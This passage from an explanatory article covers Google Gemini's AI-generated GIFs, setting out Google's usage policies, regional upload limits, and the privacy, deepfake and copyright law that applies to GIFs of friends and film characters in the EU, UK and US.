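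These rules cover Gemini users in Germany and France but not in the UK, which is outside the EU. A company based outside the EU can still come under the Act if people in the EU use its AI system's output.

### Google's own rules

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies to everything Gemini makes. In its model card for the first Omni Flash, Google DeepMind summarises the main prohibitions: dangerous or illegal activities, attacks on the security of online services, sexually explicit, violent or hateful content, and misinformation. The full policy also forbids impersonating someone to deceive, and using personal data without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

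Users also need the right to use any photos they upload. In *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, Google tells them not to violate other people's copyright or privacy, and not to make or share videos that deceive, harass or harm anyone. Google can remove a video if its systems detect a possible violation, and can close the account of someone who breaks the rules. The page dates from August, before Gemini could make GIFs, but the policy it is based on covers Google's generative AI in general.

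Like Gemini's image tool, its video tool has an age limit. Google DeepMind marks Omni as "18+" in the Gemini app, and Google has not announced an exception for GIFs.

According to the model card, specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model produce forbidden content, a practice called red-teaming. Automated systems did the same on a larger scale, and Google carried out ethics and safety reviews before the release. The tests covered both deliberate misuse and failures in response to innocent requests. A failure of the second kind would be a sexualised picture in response to a request for a woman dancing at a wedding.

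Google also filters the finished product's output with what the model card calls "advanced production filters". The card doesn't explain what they block, how often they fail or how often they block harmless requests. It also gives no red-teaming results, so outsiders know what kinds of tests Google ran but not how well Omni did on them.

Omni Flash can change what a person says in a video, but according to the card, Google was holding back this ability while it studied the risks. The restriction matters less for GIFs, which have no sound and so cannot contain a false voice. However, a false caption can have much the same effect, and people can add one in another app after Google's filters have approved the picture.

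### Video uploads in Germany, France and the UK

A regional limit on the August help page could affect GIFs. Google did not allow people to upload videos for editing in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland, the UK and some US states. This limit covers three of the countries with free access to GIFs, including Germany and France, which are in the EEA. All three could therefore have a reduced version of the tool.

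If the limit applies, a user in Berlin could describe a cat with a flapping cape, or upload a photo of the cat, but couldn't upload a clip of it jumping off a shelf. A paid plan probably wouldn't help, because the page ties the limit to the region and lists no exception for subscribers.

GIFs probably have the same limit, since the same model makes them. The August page also allows five images and one video per request, the same numbers that Ny Ando A. gave for GIFs, so Google seems to have reused its video tool's upload rules. But the limit applies to "video edits", and Google could treat making a GIF as a different use. It could also have lifted the limit since August. Neither McNeal nor Ammon News mentions any regional difference in uploads.

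So it is unconfirmed whether people in these three countries can make GIFs from video, but they can check whether Gemini gives them the option to add a video. Google doesn't explain the limit or name the US states. Privacy law may be a reason, since some states, such as Illinois and Texas, have special rules on face and voice data, and European law is also strict about it.

### A reaction GIF of a friend

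Suppose a user has a photo of a friend at a birthday party and asks Gemini to make him roll his eyes. The photographer normally owns the copyright in the photo, while the friend has a separate interest in how others use his face. A user who took the photo therefore normally owns the copyright, but doesn't automatically have the right to use the friend's face. If the photo is a selfie the friend posted, the user has neither right.

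Google requires the user to have the right to upload the photo and to respect the friend's privacy. It doesn't explicitly require written permission from everyone in a picture. Google offers a clearer form of consent through avatars, which are digital versions of themselves that people create for use in videos. Google DeepMind advertises on its page that users can share their avatars with friends and decide who may use them and when. An answer further down the page says that only the owner can use an avatar, but it probably predates sharing. Google has not confirmed that avatars work in GIFs.

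There is a straightforward case for allowing the GIF. Friends have long drawn caricatures of each other and captioned embarrassing photos, and a private joke is one of the best reasons to generate a GIF instead of searching for one. Requiring proof of consent for every face would block far more harmless jokes than nasty ones.

The friend did not roll his eyes, but if the GIF is realistic, people who receive it later may think he did. A joke that everyone in the original chat understood may look very different in a message to his boss. The friend can't easily recall the GIF, and the marks that could prove its origin may have been lost as it was shared.

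Since 2024, Article 226-8 of the French criminal code has covered sharing AI-generated pictures of a person without their consent. Sharing with a single third party can be enough. The offence doesn't apply if the picture is obviously AI-made or the sender says that it is. A GIF that gives someone laser eyes would probably be obvious, but a convincing eye-roll might not be, so a short note saying "made with AI" would matter. The basic penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000. In Germany, a 1907 law generally requires a person's consent before others distribute or publicly display their portrait.

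Sexual images are the clearest case for a ban. In January 2026, British and EU regulators opened investigations after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photos. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. Google's policy forbids such images regardless of the user's intent.

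For an ordinary reaction GIF, it makes sense to ask the friend before sending it to anyone else. Asking takes one message, and someone who doesn't want to ask probably suspects the friend would refuse.

### A GIF of a film character

Suppose a user wants a GIF of a famous cartoon princess shrugging. The studio probably owns the copyright in the character, though privacy isn't an issue because she isn't a real person. Google tells users not to infringe copyright but leaves them to work out what that means. It publishes no list of characters that Gemini will refuse to draw, and whether Gemini makes the GIF doesn't settle whether the GIF is legal.

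Those who would allow GIFs of film characters can point out that people use these characters to talk to each other. A two-word joke about a princess who hates her job may only work if the GIF shows the princess from the film. A three-second loop also can't replace the film, and few people would pay for a licence to send a friend one GIF of a character shrugging.

European law partly supports this view. The EU's 2019 copyright directive protects people who upload existing works for caricature, parody or pastiche, and the European Parliament promised at the time that memes and GIFs would remain available. US courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, based on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. A GIF that makes fun of the princess is more likely to be allowed under either system than one that just shows her being charming.

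Studios object that Google's role goes beyond one user's small joke, because it trains the model, sells subscriptions to it and may generate the same princess for millions of people. A parody exception may protect the person who posts the GIF but not the company whose model generated it. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney over pictures of their characters. That December, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of using AI models to infringe Disney's copyrights on a massive scale.

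The day after sending that letter, Disney announced an agreement to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for AI videos. OpenAI later decided to close Sora, the app where it had planned to use them. The agreement still weakens the argument that generated clips cost studios nothing, because free copies could reduce the income from licensing characters.

A GIF of a character played by an actor may copy both the studio's character and the actor's face, and the studio's permission doesn't necessarily include the actor's. A GIF that looks like a real scene from the film could also count as a deepfake under the AI Act if a company published it.

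The user has a stronger case if the GIF comments on the character, stays in a private chat and doesn't advertise anything. A shop that posts the shrugging princess to sell shoes has a very weak case. Someone who just wants the princess to shrug may find a clip on Giphy or Tenor that the studio supplied, with the original animation and much less legal doubt.
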